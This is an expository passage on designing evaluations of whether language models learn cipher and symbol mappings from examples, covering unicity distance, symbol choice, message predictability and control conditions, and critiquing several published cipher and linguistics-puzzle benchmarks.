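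Pommerening's *Theoretical Security* lists the assumptions behind this calculation: all keys are equally likely, all meaningful texts of a given length are equally likely, and encoding does not change a text's length. The calculation also assumes that the redundancy per letter settles at a fixed value, which is reasonable for long texts but not for short ones.

The figure of 28 letters is approximate. Shannon estimated the redundancy of English to be lower, about 2.3 bits a letter, and dividing by that would give 38 letters. He arrived at about 27 by also allowing for short messages not using the whole key. His estimate agrees with experience. He reports that there is nearly always a single solution with 30 letters, and that it is usually easy to find several with 20.

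A shift cipher has 26 possible shifts (counting zero), so its key is only 4.7 bits, and the formula gives 4.7 ÷ 3.2, or about 1.5 letters. No one could identify a shift from two letters of text. Shannon worked through a passage beginning "creas", from the middle of "increases", and calculated how probable each of the 26 readings was as English. Four serious candidates remained after three letters and two after four, when the wrong reading was still the more probable, at 63%. Only the correct reading remained after the fifth letter. Pommerening attributes the gap between the formula's estimate and the five letters needed mainly to the formula's approximations, which are very poor for short texts.

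Shannon also assumed that the solver knows the type of cipher. If the solver doesn't, the type can count as part of the key. If a model had to consider 1,000 equally likely types, the key would grow by about 10 bits, and the message would need only about three more letters.

The most important assumption for a tester is that the message is ordinary language. Random numerals or letters have no redundancy, so no length of text is enough to identify an arbitrary table. A tester who asks a model to crack a code without examples must therefore choose between predictable text, which lets the model guess words, and unpredictable text, which may not contain the information needed to find the key. Solved examples supply the mapping directly, so the test message can be as unpredictable as the tester likes.

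A message can also have a unique reading without revealing the whole key. "There are three R's in strawberry" has 27 letters, but only 11 different ones. If the sentence had been written in a simple substitution cipher, decoding it perfectly would have left the symbols for the other 15 letters of the alphabet unknown.

Unicity distance can also help judge a solution that has already been found. In *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher*, von zur Gathen (2022) used it to support the solution that three codebreakers found in 2020 to a 51-year-old message from the Zodiac killer. He put the unicity distance for that type of cipher between 80 and 152 symbols, and the message has 340. Shannon assumed a solver with unlimited time, so a message long enough to have only one solution can still be too hard for a model. He noted that two ciphers with equally large keys can take very different amounts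 of work to break.

### Rules and tables

The counts so far treat every entry in the key as separate. If the code follows a rule, a few examples may be enough to work out entries they do not show. One solved letter fixes all 26 entries of a shift cipher, but leaves 25! possible keys for an arbitrary letter table.

The smaller count applies only if the solver already knows that the code is a shift. Suppose the example shows that g stands for t. Rot-13 fits, because t is 13 places after g. Atbash, the cipher that reverses the alphabet, also fits, because g is the seventh letter from the start and t is the seventh from the end. A second solved letter would distinguish the two ciphers, unless it was t, which stands for g in both. Examples can narrow down the rules a solver is considering but cannot rule out every conceivable alternative.

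In the cipher from OpenAI's announcement of o1, each pair of code letters stands for the plain letter whose position in the alphabet is the average of theirs. Of the 676 possible pairs, 338 average to a whole number, so someone who treated the code as a table would need 338 entries. The solved example, "Think step by step", shows 15 of them, and the averaging rule supplies the rest.

Of the 27 pairs in OpenAI's test message, the 19 that are missing from the example include 16 different ones. A solver who only looked up pairs from the example would get:

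T?E?? ??? ???EE ?? ?? ST???B???Y

Three letters of the plain message, R, A and W, do not occur in the plain text of the example. R appears seven times in the message, as six different pairs (jz, pt, ky, ou, nv and lx). A solver cannot find any of these three letters by looking up pairs in the example, but averaging each of the six pairs gives R.

Knowledge of English can fill some of the gaps. "ST???B???Y" is enough for many English speakers to think of "strawberry". Filling in that word reveals six more pairs, including aa for A, df for E and ou for R. The message then reads:

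T?E?E A?? ???EE R? ?? STRAWBERRY

A model with good English might well guess the rest without finding the averaging rule. The 19 new positions are therefore less independent than they look, and the same gaps would have been much stronger evidence if the message had been less predictable.

The example gives good evidence for the rule. Once o1-preview had tried averaging on the first pair, it could check the rule on 14 others. A wrong rule that gave the right letter one time in 26 would have about a 1 in 6 × 10¹⁹ chance of passing all 14 checks.

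This calculation covers rules that are right only by luck, not rules that agree with averaging on every pair in the prompt but differ elsewhere. In all 42 pairs of the example and the test message, the code letters are either in alphabetical order or the same, so the prompt does not show what "yo" would mean. Averaging gives T, as it does for "oy". But a solver could count forwards from the first letter to the second, returning to A after Z, and stop halfway. This rule agrees with averaging on all 42 pairs but turns "yo" into G.

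Either rule decodes OpenAI's message perfectly, so the claim that o1-preview could decode messages like this one does not depend on which rule is right. To claim that the model had inferred averaging in general, a tester would need to add a solved pair in reverse order, such as "yo" for T, and then test the model on other reversed pairs.

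## Choosing symbols the model has not met and messages it cannot guess

Even when the examples determine the mapping, a model may not need them, because it may already know how to read the symbols or be able to guess the message. A tester can make both less likely by choosing unfamiliar symbols and messages that are hard to guess.

### Codes that only look new

Text that no person could read may be familiar to a model. In *À la recherche du sens perdu*, Erziev (2025) rewrote a short English instruction in obscure Unicode characters. One version used Byzantine musical signs, and GPT-4o could read it without a key or examples.

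The replacement symbols keep the alphabetical order of the letters they stand for, so the replacement is less arbitrary than it looks. Computers store the lowercase English letters as consecutive numbers, from 97 for a to 122 for z. Erziev divided Unicode into blocks of 256 characters and swapped each letter for the character in the same position in another block.

UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, preserves that order too. It writes each character outside the basic English set as two, three or four bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In the block of Byzantine signs, the letters come out like this:

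| Letter | Bytes as plain text | Bytes as a Byzantine sign |
|---|---|---|
| a | 97 | 240, 157, 129, 161 |
| b | 98 | 240, 157, 129, 162 |
| c | 99 | 240, 157, 129, 163 |
| z | 122 | 240, 157, 129, 186 |

The first three bytes are the same for every lower-case letter, and the last is the letter's ordinary number plus 64. Many models build their tokens from bytes, so a rare character may reach the model as several pieces. In that case, the model receives constant filler and a shift cipher. Erziev suggests that models learn to ignore the filler and undo the shift, much as they can read a word with an exclamation mark after every letter. Erziev calls this speculation, because the companies behind the best-performing models do not release their weights and sometimes keep their tokenizers secret.

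Erziev built 4,342 codes in this way and used each one to write "say abracadabra". The models received each encoded phrase once alone and once after the plain English word "decipher". A reply counted as a success if it contained a word within three single-character changes of "abracadabra". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, succeeded with 301 codes without "decipher" and 1,299, or 30%, with it. GPT-4o, which Erziev tested on 1,416 of the codes, succeeded with 14 without "decipher" and 13 with it. Two small models, Phi-3.5 mini and Qwen2.5 1.5B, succeeded with none.

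Another test fits the byte explanation. Erziev moved the letter's number to the front of the character's bytes, so neighbouring letters no longer became neighbouring characters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then read only 0.9% of the codes.

The phrase is a poor choice for measuring this ability. "Abracadabra" is a famous word with an unusual pattern, since its 1st, 4th, 6th, 8th and 11th letters are the same. A one-to-one code preserves that pattern, so a model could recognise the word without decoding its letters. On the other hand, Erziev tried each prompt only once, and a model that failed might have succeeded on a second attempt. The counts show that some alien-looking codes are readable, but give only a rough idea of how many.

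Models also differed in which codes they could read. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 93 codes without the hint, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read only 57 of those. Some of the difference may be chance, but a tester can't assume that a code is new to one model just because another failed to read it. Reasoning models may be able to decode a message without having seen the code in training. In informal trials, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a substitution cipher in its working and eventually decoded the message.

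If the byte explanation is right, the alphabetical order made these codes readable, and the choice of characters mattered less. A tester who assigns 26 rare characters to the letters A to Z in Unicode order has made another shift cipher. Assigning the same characters in random order removes the shift.

### Symbols that already mean something

Ordinary words are risky symbols because a model already associates them with other meanings. De Leeuw and colleagues' encoded additions show how much this matters when the model has the whole key. Every version used the same arithmetic with different symbols. Each figure below is the percentage of 50 runs that ended in the right total.

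| What the symbols look like | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters ("ahxa rcxxy rnc") | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Unrelated words ("work sum feast") | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| A statement ("she always brings coffee...") | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| A request for a long answer | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

The figures for GPT-4o and R1 are identical in the last four rows. Two unrelated models are unlikely to match like this by chance, so the published table may contain an error. The other two models also did slightly worse on the one-word questions. V3 gave six wrong or missing answers in 50 runs and o1 gave three.

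The models failed in different ways. GPT-4o attempted the calculation every time, so its errors must have come from translating the symbols or adding the numbers. On the one-word questions, R1 answered the question itself in 10% of runs and attempted neither task in another 16%. A tester who recorded only right and wrong answers would miss this difference, which matters because a reply of "Paris" doesn't show that the model can't use the key.

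In the code behind the question about the capital of France, a comma stands for 6, which is easy to overlook as a symbol. The word "one" stands for 1, so this supposedly misleading symbol is a hint. De Leeuw and colleagues also tried this question once on o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, which gave the sum of 34825 and 6071 as 9496 instead of 40896. Since 9496 is the sum of 3425 and 6071, o3 may have dropped the 8, for which the symbol was "the". People skip small words like this when they read, and a model may do something similar.

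Meaningless strings are better than misleading words for testing whether a model has the mapping. The strings of random letters probably split into several tokens each, yet all four models scored at least 94% with them, so a symbol does not have to be a single token. Misleading words are useful in a separate version of the test that measures how well a model keeps to a key under distraction.

### How predictable the message should be

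The output probability of a message is how likely it is as a piece of text, without regard to its encoded version. GPT-4's results in the 2024 shift-cipher study depended heavily on this probability, which a tester can set in advance by choosing the messages.

A separate language model can estimate it. Such a model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole message. A related measure, perplexity, averages over the tokens:

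perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a message has four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The message has a probability of 1/256 and a perplexity of 4, as if each token had been a choice among four equally likely ones.

The probability of the whole message shows how easily a model could guess it outright, while perplexity is a better guide to how easily a model could fill in the gaps after decoding part of it. No one could guess a 200-word weather report from nothing, but someone who had nine tenths of the letters could probably supply the rest.

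Missing letters are easiest to fill in when the message is a real word. If a random seven-letter string is missing two letters, there are 676 ways to fill the gaps, and knowing English does not help to choose between them.

A model may "correct" nonsense strings, as GPT-4o did when it turned "rakibo" into "ranker". This makes a wrong answer hard to interpret, though a right one is still strong evidence. Lists of unrelated real words are a compromise, because the model can still repair a word from its letters but can't use one word to predict the next.

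Random digits avoid most of the correction problem, because any string of digits is a valid number. But there are only ten symbols, so a model that knows most of the key can still decode many strings. If it has confused two of the symbols, it still decodes about half of all random three-digit strings, because those contain neither symbol, but only about one in six eight-digit strings. Longer strings also give a model with the full key more chances to make a mistake, but this drawback is small compared with how much harder they make the test of the key. A model that reads each symbol correctly 99% of the time gets 97% of three-digit strings right and 92% of eight-digit ones.

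A tester can also encode both predictable and unpredictable messages with the same key. If the two groups match in length and symbols used, the gap between their scores indicates how much the model's knowledge of likely text affects its answers.

### What realistic messages give away

Li and colleagues wanted their messages to resemble the private data people encrypt in practice. They had GPT-4o propose labels for such data, such as "Date of Birth" and "Passport Number", and experts cut the list to 89. The researchers generated texts from combinations of these labels and kept 262 after a final check.

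A model can often complete the resulting text. In the message "Medical Record Number: 987-654-321; Patient Name: James," 30 of the 35 letters belong to standard labels. The main test left the digits visible, so once a model had recognised the labels, "James" was the only part it would have trouble guessing. Names were a common source of error for both ordinary chat models and reasoning models. Li and colleagues suggest that memorization or trouble treating names consistently may be responsible, but one would also expect these errors from models that fill in labels from context.

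The solved examples also make copying possible. The researchers' published sample prompts show the words "Name" and "Number" next to their encoded forms. In a cipher such as rot-13, which always encodes a word the same way, a model could decode both words in the message above by copying their decoded forms from the examples, without working out any rule.

Li and colleagues added noise to the 40 messages with the lowest perplexity, and some of the resulting fall in accuracy could be due to added length rather than lower predictability. In one pay record, they put "scheduled" after the pay date label, "approx" after "Income" and "spec" after "Currency", added an "and", and altered the punctuation. These changes raised the number of letters to decode in that record from 29 to 51.

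Li and colleagues also split the messages into short ones, averaging 70 characters, and long ones, averaging 182. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 49% of the short messages and 48% of the long ones, so length is unlikely to explain its large drop in accuracy on the noisy messages. o1-mini decoded 34% of the short messages and 17% of the long ones, so length may explain much of its drop.

Noise can also cause a correct decoding to be marked wrong. One altered message contains the misspelling "Numbr". A model that decodes all five letters and then writes "Number" gets no credit under exact-match grading. The error shows that the model used its knowledge of English, but not that it lacked the mapping.

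The test with encoded digits also combines two effects. For messages containing sensitive numbers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy over five ciphers fell from 65% to 25% when the researchers encoded the digits along with the letters, and R1's fell from 42% to 22%. The models lost the plain digits as cues, and in most of these ciphers they also needed a separate rule for the digits. Under rot-13, for example, moving 13 places through ten digits is the same as moving three, so 1985 becomes 4218.

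The Polybius cipher allows a fairer comparison because it puts letters and digits in one six-by-six grid and replaces each with its row and column. With this cipher, encoding the digits did not reduce accuracy for R1 (39% before, 43% after) or o1-mini (40% before, 43% after). For these two models, the extra rule probably reduced accuracy more than the loss of cues did. Claude's accuracy still fell from 65% to 32%, so this explanation may not hold for every model.

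Partial credit does not solve the problem of predictable messages. Li and colleagues also measured how close each reply was to the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. Llama 3.1 70B decoded only about 1% of the rot-13 messages exactly but scored 0.58 for closeness. Some of that score comes from copying the digits, spaces and punctuation, which were not encoded.

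Realistic messages are sensible for testing how well a model decodes realistic messages. The same ciphers would give stronger evidence for a claim about the mapping itself if the model could not complete the texts from context.

### Respelling a language without breaking the puzzle

A test can use natural language and still make a model's knowledge of that language much less useful. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the contestant works out the rules and translates new phrases. But a model that already knows Welsh can answer a Welsh problem without working out the rules.

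The researchers therefore respelled each language by exchanging its letters, which leaves the grammar unchanged. The model has to find that grammar in the respelled examples, but it doesn't have to recover the original spelling, as it would in a decoding test.

Exchanging letters at random would make some of the problems unsolvable. Turkish, for instance, has a suffix meaning "without" whose vowel depends on the preceding vowel. The suffix is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. A solver can notice that the two vowels in each pair are related in sound. A respelling may exchange one whole pair for another, such as e and i for o and u, but it must not split a pair.

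Experts wrote a separate set of rules for each problem. Some letters can change places freely within a group, such as vowels whose differences don't matter to the solution. Others have to move together. If p is paired with b, t with d and k with g, there are 6 ways to rearrange the pairs, compared with 36 if p, t and k could be rearranged separately from b, d and g. Letters that are essential to the solution stay as they are, and combinations such as "sh" count as single letters.

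These restrictions still allow about 4.4 million respellings of the Somali problem, which keeps t, d, dh and sh fixed and divides the other letters into four groups. The researchers moved the letters within each group in a random cycle, so that none kept its original value.

Khouja and colleagues also removed names of languages and places that might give the answer away. They kept people's names and borrowed words that a solver might need, such as the Nepali "pēnsil". The test has up to six respellings of each problem and, including the originals, 6,995 question-and-answer pairs. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and found that every problem in it could still be solved by the same steps.

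The best score was about 59% with the original spellings and 48% with the new ones. GPT-5, the strongest model tested on the respelled problems, scored 81% on the easiest of them and 31% on the hardest. Respelling lowered scores much more for some well-known languages, by 57 to 59 percentage points on problems in Italian, Finnish and Japanese. On the two hardest levels, scores tended to fall more for languages with more speakers, as one would expect if models were using what they knew of the language.

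Models might instead have remembered the answers to published problems, so Khouja and colleagues tested four models on five problems from the 2025 competition that were not yet online. GPT-4o still fell from 16% to 9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 25% to 15%, while the two reasoning models fell by less. Five problems is a small sample, but the results suggest that knowledge of the languages matters even when the answers are new.

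Respelling may also make a problem harder for reasons unrelated to prior knowledge. The researchers gave each of 172 people, all of whom spoke only one language, one of six easy problems. Half saw a respelled version, and that half scored about 6 percentage points lower, a difference that chance alone would produce about 6% of the time. Reasoning models also scored about 6 points lower when the same problems were respelled, so the unfamiliar spelling alone could explain their whole drop on easy problems.

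GPT-5's score dropped to 29% when the researchers counted only its worst result among the six respellings of each question. They interpret the drop as a sign of brittle reasoning, but this scoring method would lower the score of any model that makes occasional errors. A model that answered a question correctly 80% of the time, regardless of spelling, would get all six versions right only 26% of the time.

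Khouja and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B the questions without the material needed to solve them, so a correct answer had to come from prior knowledge or luck. This is the most useful result for judging a correct answer. The table gives the percentage each model got right.

| Type of answer | Share of questions | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, respelled | Llama, original | Llama, respelled |
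|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.6 | 62 | 31 | 19 | 49 |
| Digit | 13.9 | 16 | 8 | 19 | 11 |
| Single character | 14 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Anything else | 71.6 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

With the original spellings, GPT-4o could sometimes simply translate, as it did when it produced the correct Welsh for "A doctor went to Wales". Respelling cut its success on the longer answers from 7% to 1%. If a model that had worked out the rules would be right 90% of the time, a correct answer would have a likelihood ratio of about 13 with the original spelling and about 90 with the new one. The second ratio is approximate because the published 1% is rounded and could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%.

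The short answers are much weaker evidence. A model asked for a digit is right about one time in ten without any of the necessary information, even after respelling. The yes-or-no results vary widely because only about six of the original questions are of this type. Both models are also old, and a newer model may know more of these languages, so it could score higher without the context.

Respelling also changes how the text splits into tokens, which might lower scores by itself. The researchers checked this with Aya 23 35B, a multilingual model from Cohere. They compared normal text with one version that had dashes between the letters and another that made each letter a separate token.

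| Form of the text | Original spelling | Respelled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.7% | 5.0% | 3.7 |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.6 |
| One token per letter | 5.3% | 3.5% | 1.8 |

Forcing the letters apart did not help with the respelled problems, and Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokenisation alone does not explain the fall. But tokenisation may matter more than they suggest. In their table, separating the letters of the original spelling lowered scores almost as much as respelling did, and the gap between the two spellings was smaller when the letters were separated in both. Separating the letters could also stop the model from recognising words it knows, which would reduce the gap for a different reason. Aya's scores are too low to settle the question, and the two altered forms also produced about nine times as many replies that the researchers could not process.

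### Building the items

In the invented digit code, ten syllables such as "lom" and "vab" stand for the digits. A tester could prepare the items for this code as follows.

1. **Draw the key at random.** A program should do this, because people tend to create patterns. Several keys are better than one. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, some respellings of the same problem were harder than others, and a few even raised the models' scores. The tester should keep the keys private and record them, so that others can check the answers later.

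2. **Inspect the tokens.** If the model's tokenizer is public, the tester can see how it splits each symbol. The symbols should appear exactly as they will in the prompt, since a space in front of a syllable can change the split. Printing "lom vab" instead of "lomvab" also prevents the end of one symbol from joining the start of the next. Ideally, every symbol has the same number of tokens. If the tokenizer is secret, the tester can ask the model to copy rows of symbols and replace any that it often gets wrong.

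3. **Match the frequencies.** The symbols should be about equally common in ordinary text. By this standard, "pid" is a slightly awkward choice, because programmers use it as an abbreviation for "process identifier". It does not suggest a digit, so it can stay if different keys assign it to different digits. The symbols should also appear about equally often in the messages. In a long English text, the commonest symbol probably stands for E, which gives part of the key away. Numerals have a similar leak, because they don't normally start with 0. In a set of 30 random numerals, any other given digit has only about a 3% chance of never coming first, so a symbol that never comes first is probably 0. Using strings of digits that may start with 0 removes this clue.

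4. **Try the items without a key or examples.** With three-digit numerals, two correct answers in 100 would happen by luck only about 0.6% of the time, so the tester should then look for a leak. It is worth trying more than one wording, since adding "decipher" more than quadrupled the number of codes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could read in Erziev's test. A score of zero is reassuring but not conclusive, because solved examples might still help the model to recognise a familiar code.

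5. **Choose the messages by probability.** For words, the tester can score a large list with a separate language model, then take some items from the top and some from the bottom, matched for length and for the symbols they use. For digits, a random draw does most of the work. *CipherBank* shows what to avoid, with its passport number Y987654321 and its card number 9876 5432 1098 7654. A model that has decoded the first few digits of either could easily guess the rest.

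## Control conditions that break or remove the mapping

Well-chosen items make it harder for a model to answer correctly without the mapping, and a control condition measures how often it still does. The tester changes one feature of the test so that the mapping is missing or different, then runs the same model again. When the mapping is missing, the score estimates the chance that a model without the mapping gives the right answer, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

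Different controls expose different routes to an answer:

| Control | What stays the same | What changes | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent code | The task, the layout and the words left in plain text | The code has no fixed key | Answering from the unencoded text |
| Deleted example | The question and the other examples | One example that the question needs is missing | Prior knowledge and guessing |
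| Conflicting key | The encoded message | The key, and so the right answer | Recall of a familiar code, or guessing a likely word |
| Simple program | The whole test | A program that knows nothing of the rule replaces the model | Items that counting or copying can solve |
| Plain version | The task | Ordinary symbols replace the code | Errors that come from the task and not the code |

### Codes with no key to learn

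Fang and colleagues used an inconsistent code as their control. They used four standard tests: judging whether film reviews (SST-2) and Amazon beauty-product reviews are favourable, choosing the best of four continuations for a short description (HellaSwag), and deciding which of two nouns fills a gap in a sentence (WinoGrande). In one version of each test, they replaced some of the tokens using a fixed key. In the control version, they replaced the same set of tokens but chose a new random replacement at each occurrence, so "school" might become "apple" in one place and "river" in another, leaving no key to find. They measured learning as the difference in accuracy between the two versions.

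The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 examples in the prompt. In each cell, the first figure is for random replacement and the second is for the fixed key.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 64.7, 72.3 | 72.6, 77.9 | 77.2, 80.2 | 80.8, 85.0 |
| Film reviews | 58.3, 63.1 | 69.0, 73.5 | 67.7, 72.7 | 70.5, 74.2 |
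| HellaSwag | 29.7, 31.9 | 52.8, 62.3 | 25.9, 26.1 | 37.1, 36.6 |
| WinoGrande | 53.7, 55.5 | 61.3, 62.5 | 53.4, 53.1 | 63.5, 63.5 |

Llama scored 72.3% on the Amazon reviews with a key to learn and 64.7% without one. Guessing between two equally common labels would score 50%, so about two thirds of Llama's advantage over guessing came from something other than learning the key. Without this control, the 72.3% would look like good evidence of learning. Gemma scored 80.8% without a key, higher than Llama's score with one.

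The unencoded words explain much of this. One encoded review still contains "tried it for cosmetic", "didn" and "work", so a reader can guess without decoding anything that the customer was unhappy.

These scores limit how much one correct label can prove. Even if a model with the key judged every review correctly, the likelihood ratio for a correct answer would be only 1/0.647, or about 1.5, for Llama and 1.2 for Gemma. A tester would need many reviews, and a comparison between the two versions, to learn much about the key.

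The fixed key gave higher scores in 13 of the 16 comparisons. In the other three, Gemma scored the same on WinoGrande and half a point lower on HellaSwag, and OLMo scored 0.3 points lower on WinoGrande. Some of the small gaps mean little because the model could barely do the task. OLMo's 26% on HellaSwag is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so removing the key could hardly lower it. OLMo's 0.2-point gain there is highly significant by the researchers' test, but it amounts to fewer than ten answers out of at most about 3,000, which is too few to support that result.

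The control matters even more when comparing models. With the fixed key, Llama 3.1 70B scored 82.0% on the Amazon reviews, almost ten points more than the 8B model. With random replacement, it scored 13 points more than the 8B model, so the gap between fixed-key and random scores was only 4.3 points for the 70B model, compared with 7.6 for the 8B. The larger model was mostly better at judging partly readable reviews, rather than at learning the code.

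More examples did widen the gap for the 8B model on these reviews, from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with 50. This is consistent with the model learning something from the examples, but it may not have learned what the swapped words stand for. If "love" always becomes "today", favourable reviews will often contain "today", and a model can learn that association without connecting "today" to "love". Random replacement removes both this shortcut and the key, so the gap could come from losing either one. The shortcut is easier to use because the examples share swapped words with the review under test. A tester could block it by choosing examples in which each swapped word appears equally often in favourable and unfavourable reviews.

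The two versions may also differ in word frequency. The fixed key exchanges tokens only within groups of similar frequency, to stop rare words from replacing common ones, but the paper defines random replacement as a draw from all the swapped tokens. If the experiments followed that definition, the control reviews contained more rare words, which could lower scores even for a model that learned nothing.

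Fang and colleagues also looked for the mapping inside Llama 3.1 8B using the logit lens, which turns a model's intermediate calculations into a ranking of likely next tokens. They swapped 30 common words for 30 others, then checked the ranking just before each swapped word. With a fixed key, the model's later layers gradually came to rank the replacement above the original word. With random replacement, they found no trend.

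They call this evidence promising but weak, and it has a simple alternative explanation. The same replacement words keep coming back under the fixed key, while few do under random replacement. A model that expects recent words to recur would therefore rank the replacements higher under the fixed key without linking them to the originals. The evidence would be more convincing if a replacement rose in the ranking only where the original word would fit.

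An inconsistent code is most useful when the items leave some text readable. It is less useful for the invented digit code, where ten syllables stand for the digits, because every part of the message is encoded and the messages are random. With random replacement, a model should match the tester's three-digit numeral only about once in 900 tries. A higher score would suggest a leak, such as the answer appearing elsewhere in the prompt.

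### Deleting an example that the answer needs

A tester can also remove one piece of the mapping and see whether the answers that depend on it get worse. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) did this with 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, which also supplied the problems for *LINGOLY-TOO*. Each puzzle has 16 translated examples on average.

They gave each example a Question Damage Score:

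damage score = number of questions that need a word found only in that example

If an example scores above zero, at least one question depends on it alone. A program can compute the score before any model is tested by splitting the text at spaces, finding the words that occur in only one example, and looking for those words in the questions and official answers. By this measure, 46 of the 53 puzzles have at least one such example, and the other seven can still be solved if any single example is removed.

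In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, the word "hoti" ("is") appears only in the sentence "samano tathāgato hoti" ("The philosopher is enlightened"). Majmudar and Filatova identify two questions that require this word. One is to translate "rājo gāmassa devo hoti" into English, and the other is to translate "The meaning of the world is god" into Pali.

The researchers made two altered versions of each puzzle, one without a randomly chosen example and one without the example with the highest damage score. They ran three models once on each version, including the original, and told them to rely only on the examples and to write "N/A" if a question could not be solved. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers per puzzle, counting abstentions as wrong.

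| Model | Original | Random deletion | Targeted deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3 | 24.1 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0 | 69.7 | 66.2 |

Scores fell only slightly, but large falls were hardly possible. If a deletion damages two of eight questions, a model that loses only those two drops by 25 points, and a model that would have missed them anyway doesn't drop at all. Majmudar and Filatova argue the same point from individual puzzles.

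The models rarely abstained. Across the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on two, Gemini on six and Claude on 30. Some of these abstentions were not caused by the deletion, since the model had also abstained on the original puzzle. Excluding them leaves none for GPT-5.4, two for Gemini and 21 for Claude, but Claude's were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions.

Claude's abstentions also seem to depend little on the evidence. It abstained on 13 of the original puzzles, then answered eight of those after the random deletion and nine after the targeted one. When the researchers removed every example, Claude abstained on only four puzzles. A model that answers a damaged question may therefore be guessing, so the fact that it answered doesn't show that it had another source for the answer.

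Correct answers to damaged questions would be more informative. To find candidate questions, the researchers asked each model whether the original answers were still valid for the altered puzzle. Gemini's responses matched the damage score most often, and it classified 33 of the 46 puzzles with an essential example as unsolvable after the targeted deletion. But the researchers' question is ambiguous, because a correct translation stays correct whether or not the examples support it.

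On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. It improved on seven and tied on 14, including one where it scored zero on both versions. Majmudar and Filatova argue that reasoning from the remaining examples cannot account for these results. They suggest recall from training as one possible explanation.

The count of 21 leaves out the puzzles on which Gemini did worse. Gemini judged 34 puzzles unsolvable after the targeted deletion. Its score fell on 16 of them, stayed the same on 11 and rose on 7.

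A tie also does not mean that Gemini answered the damaged questions correctly. On the Pali puzzle it scored 88% in all three versions, which is seven questions out of eight. Deleting "hoti" does little harm to the question that asks for English, because a solver who reads "king", "village's" and "god" can easily supply "is". The question that asks for Pali is much harder without the word. Gemini's scores need no special explanation if that was the one question it missed each time. But if it wrote "hoti" after the deletion, it almost certainly knew some Pali. The puzzle score is not enough to tell which happened.

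A solver can also rebuild some apparently lost words from their parts. The same Pali example is the only one with "samano" ("philosopher"), so under the scoring rule, deleting it should also damage the question "The philosopher sits down." But another example contains "samane" ("philosophers"), and the words for "minister" and "disciple" show that a single subject ends in -o. A good solver can work out "samano" from those. The word-based score would therefore count an answerable question as unanswerable here, although the researchers describe the score as conservative.

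Chance could explain some of the improvements, since each model was tested on each version only once. In the Yawalapiti puzzle, Gemini's score fell from 55% to 32% after a deletion it had labelled harmless and rose to 59% after one it had labelled fatal. Either those labels are unreliable or scores can move by more than 20 points for other reasons. The largest improvement after a targeted deletion was 20 points, on the Cherokee puzzle. Running the original puzzles several times would show how much scores vary without any deletions.

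After the targeted deletion, Gemini still answered every question correctly on the Estonian, Welsh and Swedish puzzles. These results are harder to dismiss because, if the deleted examples really were needed for some questions, Gemini answered those questions without them. All three languages have plenty of text online, so prior knowledge is a reasonable explanation, though Gemini may have worked out the missing words from the remaining ones.

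The digit code avoids most of these problems. Its key is random, so a model cannot have learned it in training, and the symbols have no parts that recur elsewhere. If the tester deletes "pid vab gup = 518", three answers to "gup bax dof" remain possible, and a model can only guess, with a one in three chance of being right. On "bax dof rux", which uses no symbol from the deleted example, it should do as well as before.

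The tester should therefore use many damaged and undamaged items and score the two groups separately. If accuracy falls to about one third on the damaged items only, the model was using the deleted example. If accuracy falls on both groups, the deletion has disrupted something more general. If it falls on neither, the model is getting its answers from something other than the deleted example.

### Keys that contradict what the model remembers

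When a tester removes evidence, a model can fail for many reasons. A conflicting key instead gives the model enough evidence for a different answer, so the tester can check whether the model gives that answer.

In rot-13, "fgnl" decodes to "stay", but in rot-12 the same string decodes to "tubz". If a tester says the code is rot-12 and the model answers "stay", it has not used the key. It may have recognised rot-13 or picked a likely word. An answer of "rszx" would suggest that the model shifted the letters by 12 but forwards instead of backwards.

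The 2024 shift-cipher study did not establish whether GPT-4 took the shift from the prompt's description or from memory, because both indicated rot-13. Labeling a familiar rot-13 string as rot-12 in the prompt tests this by making the two sources conflict.

One conflicting item can still mislead. A model may work out "tubz", decide that the tester has made a mistake, and answer "stay" to be helpful. The prompt should say that messages may not be English words, and a comprehension check beforehand can confirm that the model has understood this. The tester can also use a second string, "efmk", which is "stay" in rot-12, and try both strings with both keys:

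| Encoded message | Correct answer if told rot-12 | Correct answer if told rot-13 |
|---|---|---|
| fgnl | tubz | stay |
| efmk | stay | rszx |

A model that always applies rot-13 gets only the right-hand column correct. A model that always looks for an English word answers "stay" four times. Both score 50%, but with different patterns of answers. Barring lucky guesses, only a model that uses the stated key should get all four right. Four items are too few for a real test, but a program can generate as many such pairs as the tester needs.

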